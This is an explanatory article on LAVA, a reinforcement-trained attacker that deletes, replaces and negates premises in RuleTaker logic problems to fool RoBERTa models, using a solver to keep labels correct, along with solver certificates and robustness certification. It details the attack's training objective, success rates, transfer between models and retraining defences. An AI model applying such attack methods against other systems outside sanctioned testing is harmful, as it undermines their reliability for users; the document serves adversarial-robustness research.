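L = Σ p_A(q′, c′) · log p_T(ŷ | q′, c′), with ŷ = 1 − 𝟙(c′ ⊨ q′)

The sum covers all the edited problems that the attacker could produce. The solver computes 𝟙(c′ ⊨ q′), which is 1 if the edited premises entail the edited query under RuleTaker's conventions and 0 if they don't. The constraint on ŷ makes it the wrong answer to the *edited* problem, so L is the average log-probability that the target model gives to a wrong answer.

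Gaskell and colleagues start from a slightly different quantity, the logarithm of the average probability of a wrong answer:

J = log Σ p_A(q′, c′) · p_T(ŷ | q′, c′)

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so L is a lower bound on J. Suppose the attacker chooses equally often between two sets of edits, and the model's probability of a wrong answer is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. J is then log 0.5, about −0.69, and L is about −1.20. The gap closes if the attacker always picks the better set, which maximises both J and L. Replacing J with L therefore doesn't change what an ideal attacker would do, and L is easier to estimate from random samples. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (Mnih and Gregor, 2014) trained networks with hidden variables by maximising a bound of this kind, and LAVA follows the same approach with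 the edits as hidden variables.

### Learning through a solver

Neural networks usually learn by working out how a small change in each weight would affect the result. That is impossible here, because a solver's output jumps between True and False and has no useful slope. REINFORCE, a family of learning rules from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the difficulty. The attacker tries some edits, receives a score, and makes those edits more or less likely depending on the score. On average, this moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected score. For LAVA the gradient is

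∇L = Σ (log p_T(ŷ | q′, c′) − b) · ∇p_A(q′, c′)

LAVA differentiates only the attacker's probabilities. The solver and the target model supply only the number in brackets, so the attacker needs no access to their inner workings. In practice, LAVA estimates the sum from edits drawn at random.

The number b is a baseline, a moving average of recent scores. The scores are log-probabilities, which are never positive, so without a baseline every attempt would make its edits less likely, with successful attempts reducing the likelihood by a smaller amount. Suppose a successful attack scores −0.1 and a failed one −4. Subtracting a baseline of −3 gives +2.9 for the successful attack, which makes its edits more likely, and −1 for the failed one, which makes its edits less likely.

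Subtracting b doesn't bias the result. The attacker's probabilities add up to 1 whatever its weights are, so Σ ∇p_A = ∇1 = 0, and the term with b vanishes from the sum. Subtracting b does reduce the noise in estimates from samples, which is important because Mnih and Gregor found the plain estimate too noisy to use for their networks.

LAVA's training is noisy partly because each attack gets a single score, which applies to all of its edits. In the attack on Dave, deleting "Charlie is blue" earned as much credit as deleting "Charlie is furry", although only the second deletion affected the answer. The attacker can learn the difference only from many problems, across which useless edits succeed no more often than average.

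### Why old labels would ruin the attacker

If LAVA skipped the solver and kept each problem's original label, the attacker would earn a high score whenever the target model's answer differed from that label. Even against a model that reasons perfectly, the attacker could easily do this by negating every query and leaving the premises alone. The model would correctly reverse its answer, but the new answer would be scored as wrong because it no longer matched the original label.

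This incentive is strong. If the model gives 98% probability to the right answer after the negation, the attack scores log 0.98, or −0.02, with the old label, which is almost the best possible score. With the solver's label it scores log 0.02, or −3.9. The old label also penalizes the attacker for finding real failures. If a deletion changes the right answer but the model keeps its original one, the old label counts the model as correct, and the attacker learns to avoid that deletion. Gaskell and colleagues therefore insist on using the solver's label in the attacker's training as well as in the final count.

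This makes old labels more harmful here than in an attack without training. If a fixed attack uses old labels, a solver can relabel the results later and correct the count. Relabelling a badly trained attacker's output would also correct the count, but it couldn't recover the good attacks that the attacker had learned not to make.

### How often the attacks succeed

The main target was the same RoBERTa-large model as in the synonym attacks, and its accuracy before any edits was 99.3%. The attacker had one attempt at each of the 20,192 test problems. Sentence overlap in the table measures how much of the original problem survives, and is 100% when every sentence is unchanged.

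| Attack on RoBERTa-large | Success rate | Sentence overlap |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, relabelled by the solver | 10.1% | 88.9% |
| Random choice among LAVA's edits | 10.4% | 66.9% |
| Random choice, favouring premises that share words with the query | 12.1% | 65.3% |
| HotFlip, relabelled by the solver | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| LAVA | 28.6% | 67.6% |
| LAVA without deletion | 10.0% | 74.3% |
| LAVA without replacement | 10.9% | 80.3% |
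| LAVA without negation | 25.1% | 68.4% |

Random edits are the best comparison for the trained attacker, because both use the same three edits and change about the same amount of text. Random edits raised the model's error rate from 0.7% to 10.4%, so a good part of its weakness appears without searching for it. Training the attacker raised the error rate to nearly three times that. Word overlap with the query explains little of this gain, since favouring premises with more overlap added less than two points.

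The comparison with the synonym attacks is less fair, to both sides. HotFlip searched by brute force, whereas LAVA made one attempt. But HotFlip reached 21.5% while changing far less of the text than LAVA and without using edits designed for logic. Both HotFlip and TextFooler also searched for changes relative to the old label, because alexgaskell10's code relabels their output with the solver only after they have run. A synonym attack that used the solver during its search might have done better.

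Deletion and replacement seem to depend on each other. When either was removed, LAVA did about as well as random edits with all three operations, whereas removing negation mattered much less. This fits the attack on Dave, where replacements made two proofs depend on one fact and a deletion then removed it. Part of the drop without deletion or replacement may come from making fewer edits, as the higher overlap suggests.

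LAVA's success rate also rose with proof length, the number of premises in the proof. Gaskell and colleagues report rates of 0% for length zero, 19% for one, 30% for two and 47% for three or more. A proof has length zero when no fact or rule could yield the query, as when the query is "Erin is kind" and nothing in the problem would make anyone kind. Deleting premises cannot change that, and no other edit can add such a fact or rule. These problems make up 20% of the test set, so LAVA's success rate on the rest was about 36%.

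They attribute the trend to longer problems being harder. If this means the original problems are harder, it can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-large did well on long proofs without any attack. The version that Clark and colleagues trained on the full range of depths scored at least 98.4% at every depth. A longer proof also gives the attacker more premises whose deletion could matter.

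### More attempts and other target models

Because the attacker draws its edits at random, it can attack the same problem repeatedly and keep the best attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the success rate rose to 47%, or 49% according to another passage of the paper.

If every attempt on every problem had an independent 28.6% chance of success, 16 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of problems. In fact, LAVA failed all 16 attempts on about half of them. A fifth of the test set has proofs of length zero, and LAVA never succeeded on those problems in its single-attempt test. The model may have really understood the other problems on which LAVA failed, or the attacker may have kept drawing nearly the same edits.

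Gaskell and colleagues also attacked two smaller models, succeeding 30.1% of the time against RoBERTa-base and 52.5% of the time against DistilRoBERTa. An attack counts as successful whenever the model answers the edited problem incorrectly. DistilRoBERTa got 24.3% of the original problems wrong, so some of the successes against it were probably errors it would have made anyway.

LAVA's attacks on one model usually worked on another. Of those that fooled RoBERTa-large, 84% also fooled RoBERTa-base and 82% fooled DistilRoBERTa. For attacks transferred from RoBERTa-large to RoBERTa-base, the rate was 65% with TextFooler and 55% with HotFlip. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that LAVA finds "global" weaknesses rather than quirks of a single model. However, all three models belong to the RoBERTa family and learned the task from the same dataset, so they could easily share weaknesses that a different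 kind of model would not have.

### Why the number of edits has a limit

In early experiments, the attacker reached a high success rate by changing most of the premises. The labels were still correct, but the edited problems no longer resembled the target model's training data. When a model fails on such a problem, it is hard to tell whether the cause is bad reasoning or unfamiliar input. Gaskell and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to three deletions and three replacements. Higher limits raised the success rate but made the problems less similar to the training data, and the team judged three of each to be the best compromise.

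LAVA's edits are still large by the usual standard for adversarial examples, which calls for minimal changes. In the attack on Dave, seven of the 13 original premises remain unchanged, and the edited problem has ten premises. Counting only premises, the overlap is 2 × 7 / (13 + 10), or about 61%, which is a little below LAVA's average.

The attacker made 2.3 replacements per problem on average, fewer than it was allowed. This surprised Gaskell and colleagues, because each replacement adds a reasoning step and should make the problem harder. Some problems have only a few facts to replace, which may partly explain the result.

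### Retraining the target model on the attacks

If the attacks expose gaps in what the target model learned, training on them should help close the gaps. Gaskell and colleagues used the trained attacker to edit the original training, validation and test problems. They then continued training the target model on a mixture of original and edited problems, and tested it on both kinds.

| Target model | Edited problems, before → after | Original problems, before → after |
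|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4% → 96.9% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9% → 94.9% | 97.9% → 98.6% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5% → 85.4% | 75.7% → 89.1% |

The 71.4% is 100% minus the 28.6% success rate, so the edited test set includes both failed and successful attacks. Retraining removed almost nine-tenths of RoBERTa-large's errors on this set. Correct labels were essential because a model trained on the same problems with their old labels would have learned wrong answers whenever an edit changed the right one.

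The improvement on original problems suggests that the model kept its original skill while learning a new one. RoBERTa-large had little room to improve, and its gain corresponds to about 80 of the 20,192 problems. DistilRoBERTa gained more than 13 points, but it had not mastered the original task, and almost any extra training data might have helped it. A comparison with a model retrained on randomly edited problems would show how much the attacker's choices contributed.

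The results also don't show that the retrained model is hard to attack, because its test problems came from the attacker trained against the original model. An attacker trained against the retrained model might find other weaknesses, but Gaskell and colleagues don't report training one.

### What kinds of mistakes the attacks found

Gaskell and colleagues read through successful attacks and describe three recurring mistakes. They give no counts, so it isn't clear how much of the 28.6% each accounts for.

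The model often mistakenly answers True when the query appears as a condition in a rule, as though the rule stated it as a fact. The new rule about Erin, for example, begins "If Fiona is round and Dave is big", where "Dave is big" is the query. The replacement edit creates such a rule whenever it draws the queried fact as a condition.

Another mistake occurs when the attacker deletes a fact from the start of a long proof and the model keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the query but stops before it has checked the whole proof. Clark and colleagues' deletion test had already shown a milder form of this mistake. The attack on Dave involves both mistakes, so we can't tell from it which one misled the model.

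Later work found a similar weakness in other models. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) removed a key rule from problems that all followed one basic template. They counted a problem as correct only if the model answered all of its queries correctly. BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama scored 100% on the intact problems but between 25% and 30% after the rule was removed. GPT-4o scored 79% before and 82% after.

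The remaining mistake involves rules that apply to everyone. The model confuses "if someone is happy then they like John" with "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". It also has trouble with rules that mix a named person with "someone", where "they" could seem to refer to either. LAVA's edits cannot create rules of this kind, so the attacker can't exploit the weakness on purpose. Gaskell and colleagues noticed the weakness because many of the problems the model got wrong already contained such rules, and they suggest letting future attackers write new rules.

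They interpret the first two mistakes as shortcuts but think shortcuts play a minor part overall, since otherwise the model would fail more often. The models they attacked date from 2019 and learned the task only from RuleTaker. RuleTaker's proofs take at most five steps, and three replacements can add at most three more. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim found in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) that current frontier models make few mistakes on short Prolog proofs, although most do little better than chance beyond ten steps. LAVA's success rate against RoBERTa-large is therefore a poor guide to how often the same edits would fool a current model.

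## What the solver's verdict guarantees, premise by premise

Gaskell and colleagues describe LAVA as guaranteeing logical consistency. The guarantee is really the conclusion of an argument, and only part of that argument is about the solver. The recorded label is the correct answer to the edited text if:

1. the text is exactly the rendering of the edited program,
2. a reader takes each template sentence to mean its formula,
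3. the solver uses the convention that the model was told to use,
4. the solver's answer is right, and
5. the problem has one determinate answer.

Premises 4 and 5 make the label correct for the program, premise 3 makes it correct under the rules the model works with, and premises 1 and 2 extend that correctness to the text. If a premise fails, the label may still be correct by luck.

### Premise 1: the text matches the program

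If a bug deletes "Tall people are nice" from the text of the five-line problem about Mark, Sarah and John but leaves the rule in the program, the solver still derives that John is nice and records True. The text now has no rule about who is nice, so under the closed-world assumption the right answer is False. A model that answers False has reasoned correctly, but the attack still counts as a success.

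LAVA guards against mismatches between the text and its logic program by using the same code to apply every edit to both. A further test is to regenerate the text from the edited logic program and compare it with the edited text. This works only if the dataset records which template it used for each rule, because the RuleTaker generator picks one of three at random, and the same formula can appear as "All red people are smart" or "If someone is red then they are smart."

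A mismatch can also arise when the solver reads its input. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a new SMT solver, Sundance, that outputs a proof with each verdict of "unsatisfiable". Sundance ignores the commands that withdraw a statement and treats everything in a script as one problem. If a script tests the premises with "not Q" and then with Q to get an open-world label, Sundance would put both into the same problem and find it unsatisfiable whatever the premises were. The proof would be valid for that combined problem, but not for either of the intended tests.

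### Premise 2: readers take the sentences as intended

Consider two facts and a rule:

- Anne likes John.
- Bob is happy.
- If Anne likes John and someone is happy then they like Beth.

In the program, "they" stands for whoever is happy, so Bob likes Beth and the query "Anne likes Beth" is False. A reader who takes "they" to mean Anne will answer True. The model that LAVA attacked had trouble with such rules, but it had trained on thousands of RuleTaker problems whose labels make the intended reading clear, so calling its answer a mistake is fair. That judgment is less fair for a model that has never seen the template.

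*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports a clearer case in FLD×2, a dataset of synthetic deduction problems. The dataset's templates word most general rules with "some", as in "Some man is unplanned if …", although the formula is about every man. Two language models often replied that the premises did not cover every case, which is a reasonable objection when a rule begins with "some".

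To measure the effect, Juran and colleagues took 161 problems whose proofs use such a rule and changed only the quantifier word, for example from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are of borderline statistical significance, and most errors remained, so the wording explains only some of them. The labels were correct for the formulas, so no check on the solver would have revealed the problem with the wording.

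### Premise 3: the solver and the model use the same convention

Suppose the premises are "Bob is big" and "Big people are kind", and the query is "Bob is kind". The label is True under both the closed-world and the open-world assumption. If the attacker deletes "Bob is big", the label becomes False under the closed-world assumption and Unknown under the open-world one. If the model and the solver make different assumptions, testing the model on the original problem therefore cannot reveal the mismatch. They disagree only after the edit, and the disagreement looks like a successful attack.

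A model trained on RuleTaker learns the closed-world convention from the labels, but a general-purpose model has to get it from the prompt, because the English is the same under either convention. Training can also teach a convention unintentionally. When Juran and colleagues trained small models on problems that list every fact about a small world, the models began to answer "contradiction" to neutral problems in FOLIO, a dataset that doesn't make the closed-world assumption. Hiding some facts in the training problems and labelling the undecided statements neutral fixed this.

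### Premise 4: the solver's answer is right

Solvers are large programs and have bugs. Researchers look for them by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, generated about ten million formulas to test Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers. They reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43. Of those reported:

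- 35 were crashes, which cost the user a label but don't produce a wrong one.
- Six were cases where the solver correctly answered "satisfiable" but returned an assignment that does not satisfy the formula.
- Four were wrong verdicts, three of them in Z3.

Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had survived for more than six years.

When two solvers disagree, Sun and colleagues take the assignment from the one that returned "satisfiable" and evaluate the formula with it. If the formula comes out true, the other solver is wrong. This check cannot catch an error that both solvers make.

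Philipp found wrong verdicts too. One formula requires a set B to contain only numbers from 0 to 3, including 0, and requires the union of B with itself to have four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies it, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration. The logic-program solver clasp reported no solution for a program that has two. Philipp reported the bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed their bug and Z3's maintainers had fixed two of their three.

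A solver's option settings can also affect whether its answer is correct. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) recorded 6,661 runs in which a solver returned a wrong assignment, mostly under a few combinations of options. Checking each assignment against its formula revealed these errors.

These studies don't give an error rate for ordinary use, and they did not test ProbLog, the solver in LAVA. Sun and colleagues started from formulas that had triggered bugs before, and 11 of the bugs they found involve new or solver-specific features. RuleTaker-style problems need only facts, simple rules and negation, which solvers have handled for decades. Juran and colleagues translated 11,376 True-or-False questions from ProofWriter into their own system and derived the dataset's label every time. For problems this simple, a wrong verdict from the solver is probably the least likely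 of the five failures.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a solver's answer without trusting the solver. If the answer is "satisfiable", the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and checking it means substituting the values into the formula.

"Unsatisfiable" is harder to certify because it is a claim about every assignment. The certificate is a refutation, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction. Philipp illustrates one common format, LRAT, with four clauses:

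1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The refutation has two steps, each with a hint that names the clauses it uses:

- Step 5 adds the clause x, with the hint 1, 2. If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would then be false.
- Step 6 adds the contradiction, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false.

Finding a refutation can take a long search, but a checker only has to follow the hints.

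An Unknown label needs two countermodels, which are situations where all the premises hold, one with the query true and one with it false. When the five-line problem is read as ordinary logic, "Sarah is smart" is Unknown. In one countermodel, Mark, Sarah and John are all smart, tall and nice, and nobody is happy. The other is the same except that Sarah is happy and not smart. Anyone can confirm by reading the five lines that they all hold in both, so the premises don't determine whether Sarah is smart. Juran and colleagues attach such countermodels to their neutral problems and check them without a solver.

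| Open-world label | What certifies it |
|---|---|
| True | A refutation of the premises with "not Q", and an assignment that satisfies the premises |
| False | A refutation of the premises with Q, and an assignment that satisfies the premises |
| Unknown | Two assignments that satisfy the premises, one with Q true and one with Q false |

The assignments in the top two rows show that the premises do not contradict each other. Without these assignments, the refutation might come from a contradiction among the premises and not involve the query.

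Closed-world labels need an extra kind of proof step because of circular rules such as "if b then a" and "if a then b". Treated as equivalences, these rules give only a ↔ b, which allows both to be true, whereas a logic program makes both false. Philipp's certificates for logic programs include a step for sets of statements that could only support each other. It makes all of them false unless at least one has support from outside the set. Philipp modified clingo, the system that contains clasp, to output such certificates, and 15,662 of 15,693 runs produced one that passed two separate checkers. The certificates cover the program only after the system has copied its general rules for each individual, so an error in the copying would go unnoticed.

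### What a checker leaves to trust

If a checker accepts a certificate, it doesn't matter how the solver found the certificate or whether the solver has bugs. One has to trust the checker and the code that reads the problem instead. This is an improvement because a checker that doesn't search can be small enough to be proved correct mathematically.

A proof checker still needs its own proof of correctness. Philipp found that a checker distributed with the popular tool drat-trim accepted a refutation of (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), which is true whenever x₂ is. It accepted the last step even though the step's hints led to no contradiction. The main drat-trim program treated numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 and found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

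Philipp had AI agents write new checkers and computer-checked proofs that the checkers accept a refutation only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Two checkers for the LRAT format agreed on all 14,555 test cases and rejected all of the roughly 3,200 they should have rejected. But the proof originally covered only the checking, not the printed result. When the agents swapped two exit commands as a test, the altered program still passed verification and printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover that part.

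The parts that still have to be trusted are the proof assistant, the compilers, the code that reads files and prints results, and the specifications, which state what the checkers are supposed to check. Using two checkers with separate code reduces the risk further, since a false certificate would have to pass both.

### When the solver gives no answer

RuleTaker problems have a handful of characters and attributes, so a solver can always finish them. In full first-order logic, a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Given enough time, it will confirm every True and every False, but it will never confirm some of the Unknowns.

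Countermodels don't remove the difficulty, because some of them are infinite. For example, the premises "Everyone has an ancestor", "An ancestor of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor" and "Nobody is their own ancestor" can all be true, but only if there are infinitely many people, so no finite list of individuals can serve as a countermodel.

In practice, time-outs also depend on details that don't affect the logic. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains that SMT solvers handle "every" and "some" by guessing which individuals to try based on the form of the input, so renaming a symbol or reordering the statements can turn a successful proof into a time-out. Attackers use these edits because they provably preserve the label. In a difficult logic, the solver may therefore fail to confirm a label that is already proven, and it is then better to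 keep the label than to discard the problem.

The usual response to a time-out is to drop the problem, as Juran and colleagues do, although they mostly avoid time-outs by using logics in which a solver can always finish. Dropping problems keeps the remaining labels correct but changes which problems are in the test set. *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* (2026) tests a first-order prover on TPTP, a standard library of problems for such programs, and its results suggest how large this change can be. Among problems in full first-order form, the prover solved 1,596 of 6,827 known theorems. It settled none of the 746 problems whose conclusion is known not to follow, since it looks only for proofs. A dataset that used this prover alone and dropped everything unsettled would contain roughly the quarter of the theorems that are easiest for this prover and no Unknown labels, so a model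 could score 100% without ever recognizing that a conclusion doesn't follow.

Richardson and Sabharwal warn that leaving out hard cases can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. Leaving out time-outs also changes an attack's measured success rate. Suppose an attacker edits 1,000 problems, 300 of the edited problems fool the model, and the solver times out on another 100. The success rate is 30% if time-outs count as failures and 33% if the researchers drop them. The true rate could be as high as 40% if the model was wrong on all 100. Reporting the number of time-outs lets readers work out this range.

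### Premise 5: the problem has one answer

A solver can work perfectly and still have no single answer to report, as with two rules that depend on each other through negation:

- p if not q
- q if not p

To find a logic program's possible answers, we guess which statements are true and use the guess only to evaluate the "not" conditions. We then derive whatever follows from the program's rules. If the result matches the guess, the guess is called a stable model.

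| Guess | What then follows | Stable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | p and q | No |
| Only p is true | p | Yes |
| Only q is true | q | Yes |
| Both are true | Nothing | No |

Some sets of rules have two stable models and give no reason to prefer either. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) gives the example of a man called Dilbert, who is single if he is not a husband and a husband if he is not single. He is single in one stable model and a husband in the other. The well-founded semantics, an alternative approach, leaves both statements undefined. ProbLog accepts only programs for which the well-founded semantics makes every statement true or false, as *SMProbLog* (2021) explains, so it cannot label this example.

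Clark and colleagues discarded programs like this when they built RuleTaker, but edits can bring the problem back. Suppose an original problem reads:

- Erin is kind.
- Erin is quiet.
- If Erin is not kind then Erin is rough.
- If Erin is not rough then Erin is quiet.

Erin is kind and quiet, and not rough. LAVA's attacker may replace "Erin is kind" with "If Erin is quiet then Erin is kind" and delete "Erin is quiet". Under the remaining statements, Erin is rough if she is not kind. If she is not rough, she is quiet and therefore kind. This is the p and q cycle again, so either she is rough, or she is quiet and kind.

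If "Erin is quiet" had not been deleted, she would be kind and not rough, and the cycle would not make the answer indeterminate. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) uses the general result that if the well-founded semantics settles every statement as true or false, its answer is also the only stable model. A cycle through negation can therefore make an answer indeterminate, but whether it does depends on the rest of the program.

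Gaskell and colleagues report that ProbLog failed on negative cycles in under 2% of cases, and they counted those attacks as unsuccessful. This is a cautious choice, since a model cannot be wrong about a question with no right answer. Excluding those cases would raise LAVA's success rate against RoBERTa-large only slightly, from 28.6% to at most 29.2%. An attacker that could write its own rules might create negative cycles more often.

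In ordinary logic, the corresponding danger is contradictory premises, which entail everything. LAVA's edits couldn't introduce a contradiction even in an open-world dataset, because deleting a premise or replacing a fact with a conditional only weakens the premises. An attacker that adds or rewrites sentences could introduce one, but running the solver on the premises alone would detect it. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026), in *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, run this check when testing their compiler. They remove the condition they wanted to refute, query the solver again, and reject the result if the remaining statements contradict each other.

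Some problems in widely available collections have contradictory premises. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an automatic check for theorems whose assumptions cannot all hold, such as one about a number that is both below and above zero. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so a proof of such a theorem is uninformative. TPTP gives these problems a separate status, and the test in *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* included 529 of them in full first-order form.

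Puzzles can have the opposite problem of too many solutions. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, if Oliver says "Jacob is a knight" and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight", they could both be knights or both be knaves. A solver that stops at the first solution will record one of these as the answer, and a model that gives the other will be marked wrong. Running the solver again with a condition that excludes the first solution will detect this. If it finds another, the puzzle has no unique solution, though some questions about it may still have one answer, such as whether Oliver and Jacob are the same kind, which they are in both solutions.

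### What is proved and what is assumed

Certificates can prove premise 4 for each problem, and for ordinary logic they also show that the problem's premises are consistent and its label is determinate. Premise 1 concerns the code that edits and prints sentences, and researchers can test or formally verify that code. These methods can prove that the label is correct for the formula. Premises 2 and 3 also require that whoever reads the text takes it to mean what the formula says, and no proof can establish that, because the solver receives only the formula.

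Philipp's project had the same limit. A checker can prove that a solver's answer is right for a given query, but people have to review whether the query matches what its author meant. One specification went through six independent reviews before Philipp's team settled it, and four found serious faults. The team's software had reported full success every time.

Faults in the assumed part become more common in a dataset of adversarial examples. A misleading template affects every problem that uses it. A trained attacker can also favor these faults, because it earns the same reward whether the model reasons badly or just reads a sentence differently from the template's author. If misreadings are easier to cause, the attacker will learn to cause them. Wrong labels are therefore likely to be more common among successful attacks than in the full dataset, so the successful attacks are the problems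 most worth reading by hand.

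## What a correct label does not show about the model

If all five premises hold, the label of an edited problem is correct, and a wrong answer from the target model shows that the model fails on that problem. It doesn't show why the model failed or how it would handle other edits. A right answer also doesn't show that the model reached it by reasoning.

### Certified examples and certified robustness

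Write y(e) for the solver's label after an edit e, and f(e) for the model's answer. A certified example and certified robustness are then opposite claims about a set of edits E:

- Certified example: f(e) ≠ y(e) for some e in E.
- Certified robustness: f(e) = y(e) for every e in E.

Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that a model is robust, though one certified example is enough to refute robustness. LAVA fooled the same model on many more problems with 16 attempts at each than with one, so its single-attempt success rate partly reflected the limited search. Even if all 16 attempts on a problem fail, another attempt or a different attacker may still succeed.

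Many failed attempts can support a statistical claim. On problems with proofs of length zero, LAVA made about 4,000 attempts and never succeeded. If its true success rate there were 0.1%, the probability of that many failures in a row would be below 2%. But this rate applies only to the kinds of edits that LAVA tends to choose. No edit can connect these queries to the premises, which determines the correct answer, but the model could still answer incorrectly.

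If the set of edits is small, one can prove robustness by trying them all. In the 13-premise problem about Dave, an attacker who can delete up to three premises and optionally negate the query can produce 756 versions. A solver can label all of them, and if the model's answers all match the labels, the model is robust over this set, provided it always gives the same answer to the same text. The method soon becomes impractical, because adding LAVA's replacement edits gives tens of thousands of versions of this one problem.

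For larger sets, researchers analyse the network itself. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, describes a certificate as a number that some output of the model provably cannot exceed for any input in the set. This number may be much higher than the true maximum, and if it is too high to rule out a wrong answer, one can't tell whether the model is fragile or the method is weak. Ataei proves that finding the exact maximum can be NP-hard even for a single attention head, one of the many components a transformer uses to combine information from different words. For an explicit list of word substitutions, the exact maximum for one head is easy to compute. Ataei tested individual heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, which falls far short of certifying a complete model's answer to a logic problem. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language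 Models* (2026), SMT solvers and related methods can so far verify only small networks.

Weaker guarantees exist for larger models. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions, including on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It uses 1,000 randomly altered copies of each input, and this type of guarantee is probabilistic. *BEAVER* (2025) covers models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its bounds on the answer are certain for any given chain of reasoning, but only statistical across the chains the model might write. For one model, seven of ten prompts in a toxicity test were risky under some chains and safe under others.

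Most robustness certificates for text, such as those in *S-GBT* (2026), cover substitutions that preserve the meaning and show that the model's output stays the same. A model that answers True to every logic problem would pass such a test. On logic problems, the model's answer has to change whenever the right answer does, so a useful certificate needs either a solver's label for every edit it covers or a proof that all those edits preserve the label.

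### Right answers from surface statistics

A model can do very well on correctly labelled problems without having learned the rules that produced the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this with BERT in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using problems simpler than RuleTaker's. Each problem describes one person, with facts such as "Alice is smart", rules with one to three conditions, and no negation. The labels follow the closed-world assumption.

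BERT is capable of solving these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of derivation, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then checked whether BERT would learn to do the same from examples, which they generated in two ways:

- Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements are true.
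- Label-Priority first decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit.

Either method can produce every problem in the space. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 examples from each and trained one model on each set. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps a problem requires:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
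| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them would do about equally well on both. A model trained on a mixture of the two sets did well on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems still fell to 55.2% when the researchers adjusted Label-Priority to give statements more alternative proofs.

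Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned statistical features, meaning properties of a problem that correlate with its label, such as the number of rules. In a logic without negation, an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove any, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. Among Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules, about 93% were labelled True. These labels were correct. The correlation comes from the logic, and some version of it will appear in almost any set of problems that is not deliberately balanced.

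To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, the researchers built a set with equal numbers of True and False problems for each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on the balanced six-step problems, down from 95.5%, so it had been relying on the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

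Removing every such feature is impractical because features can be combined endlessly, and balancing the labels for even one combination can require generating many more problems. If a share p > 1/2 of the problems with some feature are True, balancing keeps only a fraction 2(1 − p) of them, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. For problems with 15 facts, p is about 0.91 and the factor is 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well raises p to 0.975 and the factor to 20, and also fixing the number of rules raises the factor to about 56.

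BERT dates from 2018, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the argument about the data doesn't depend on the model. Juran and colleagues found a much cruder feature in ProofWriter. In their True-or-False test questions, 96% of the False queries contained a negation, compared with 7% of the True ones. A model could score 94.5% without reading any premises by answering False when the query is negated and True otherwise.

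Models can also get familiar puzzles right from memory. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) rewrote 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the well-known solution. Label-changing edits help expose both kinds of shortcut. Deleting one premise can reverse the right answer while leaving the number of rules, the wording of the query and most of the text unchanged.

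### Which steps a problem requires

A model that uses no surface features may still need less reasoning than the dataset's depth label suggests. Generators often build a proof with, say, five steps, put its premises in the problem, add irrelevant sentences and record the depth as five. Five steps are therefore enough to solve the problem, but there may be a shorter proof or one that takes a different route.

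Juran and colleagues therefore count mandatory steps, the inference steps that occur in every proof under a stated set of inference rules. To test whether a step is mandatory, they forbid it and check whether the conclusion can still be derived.

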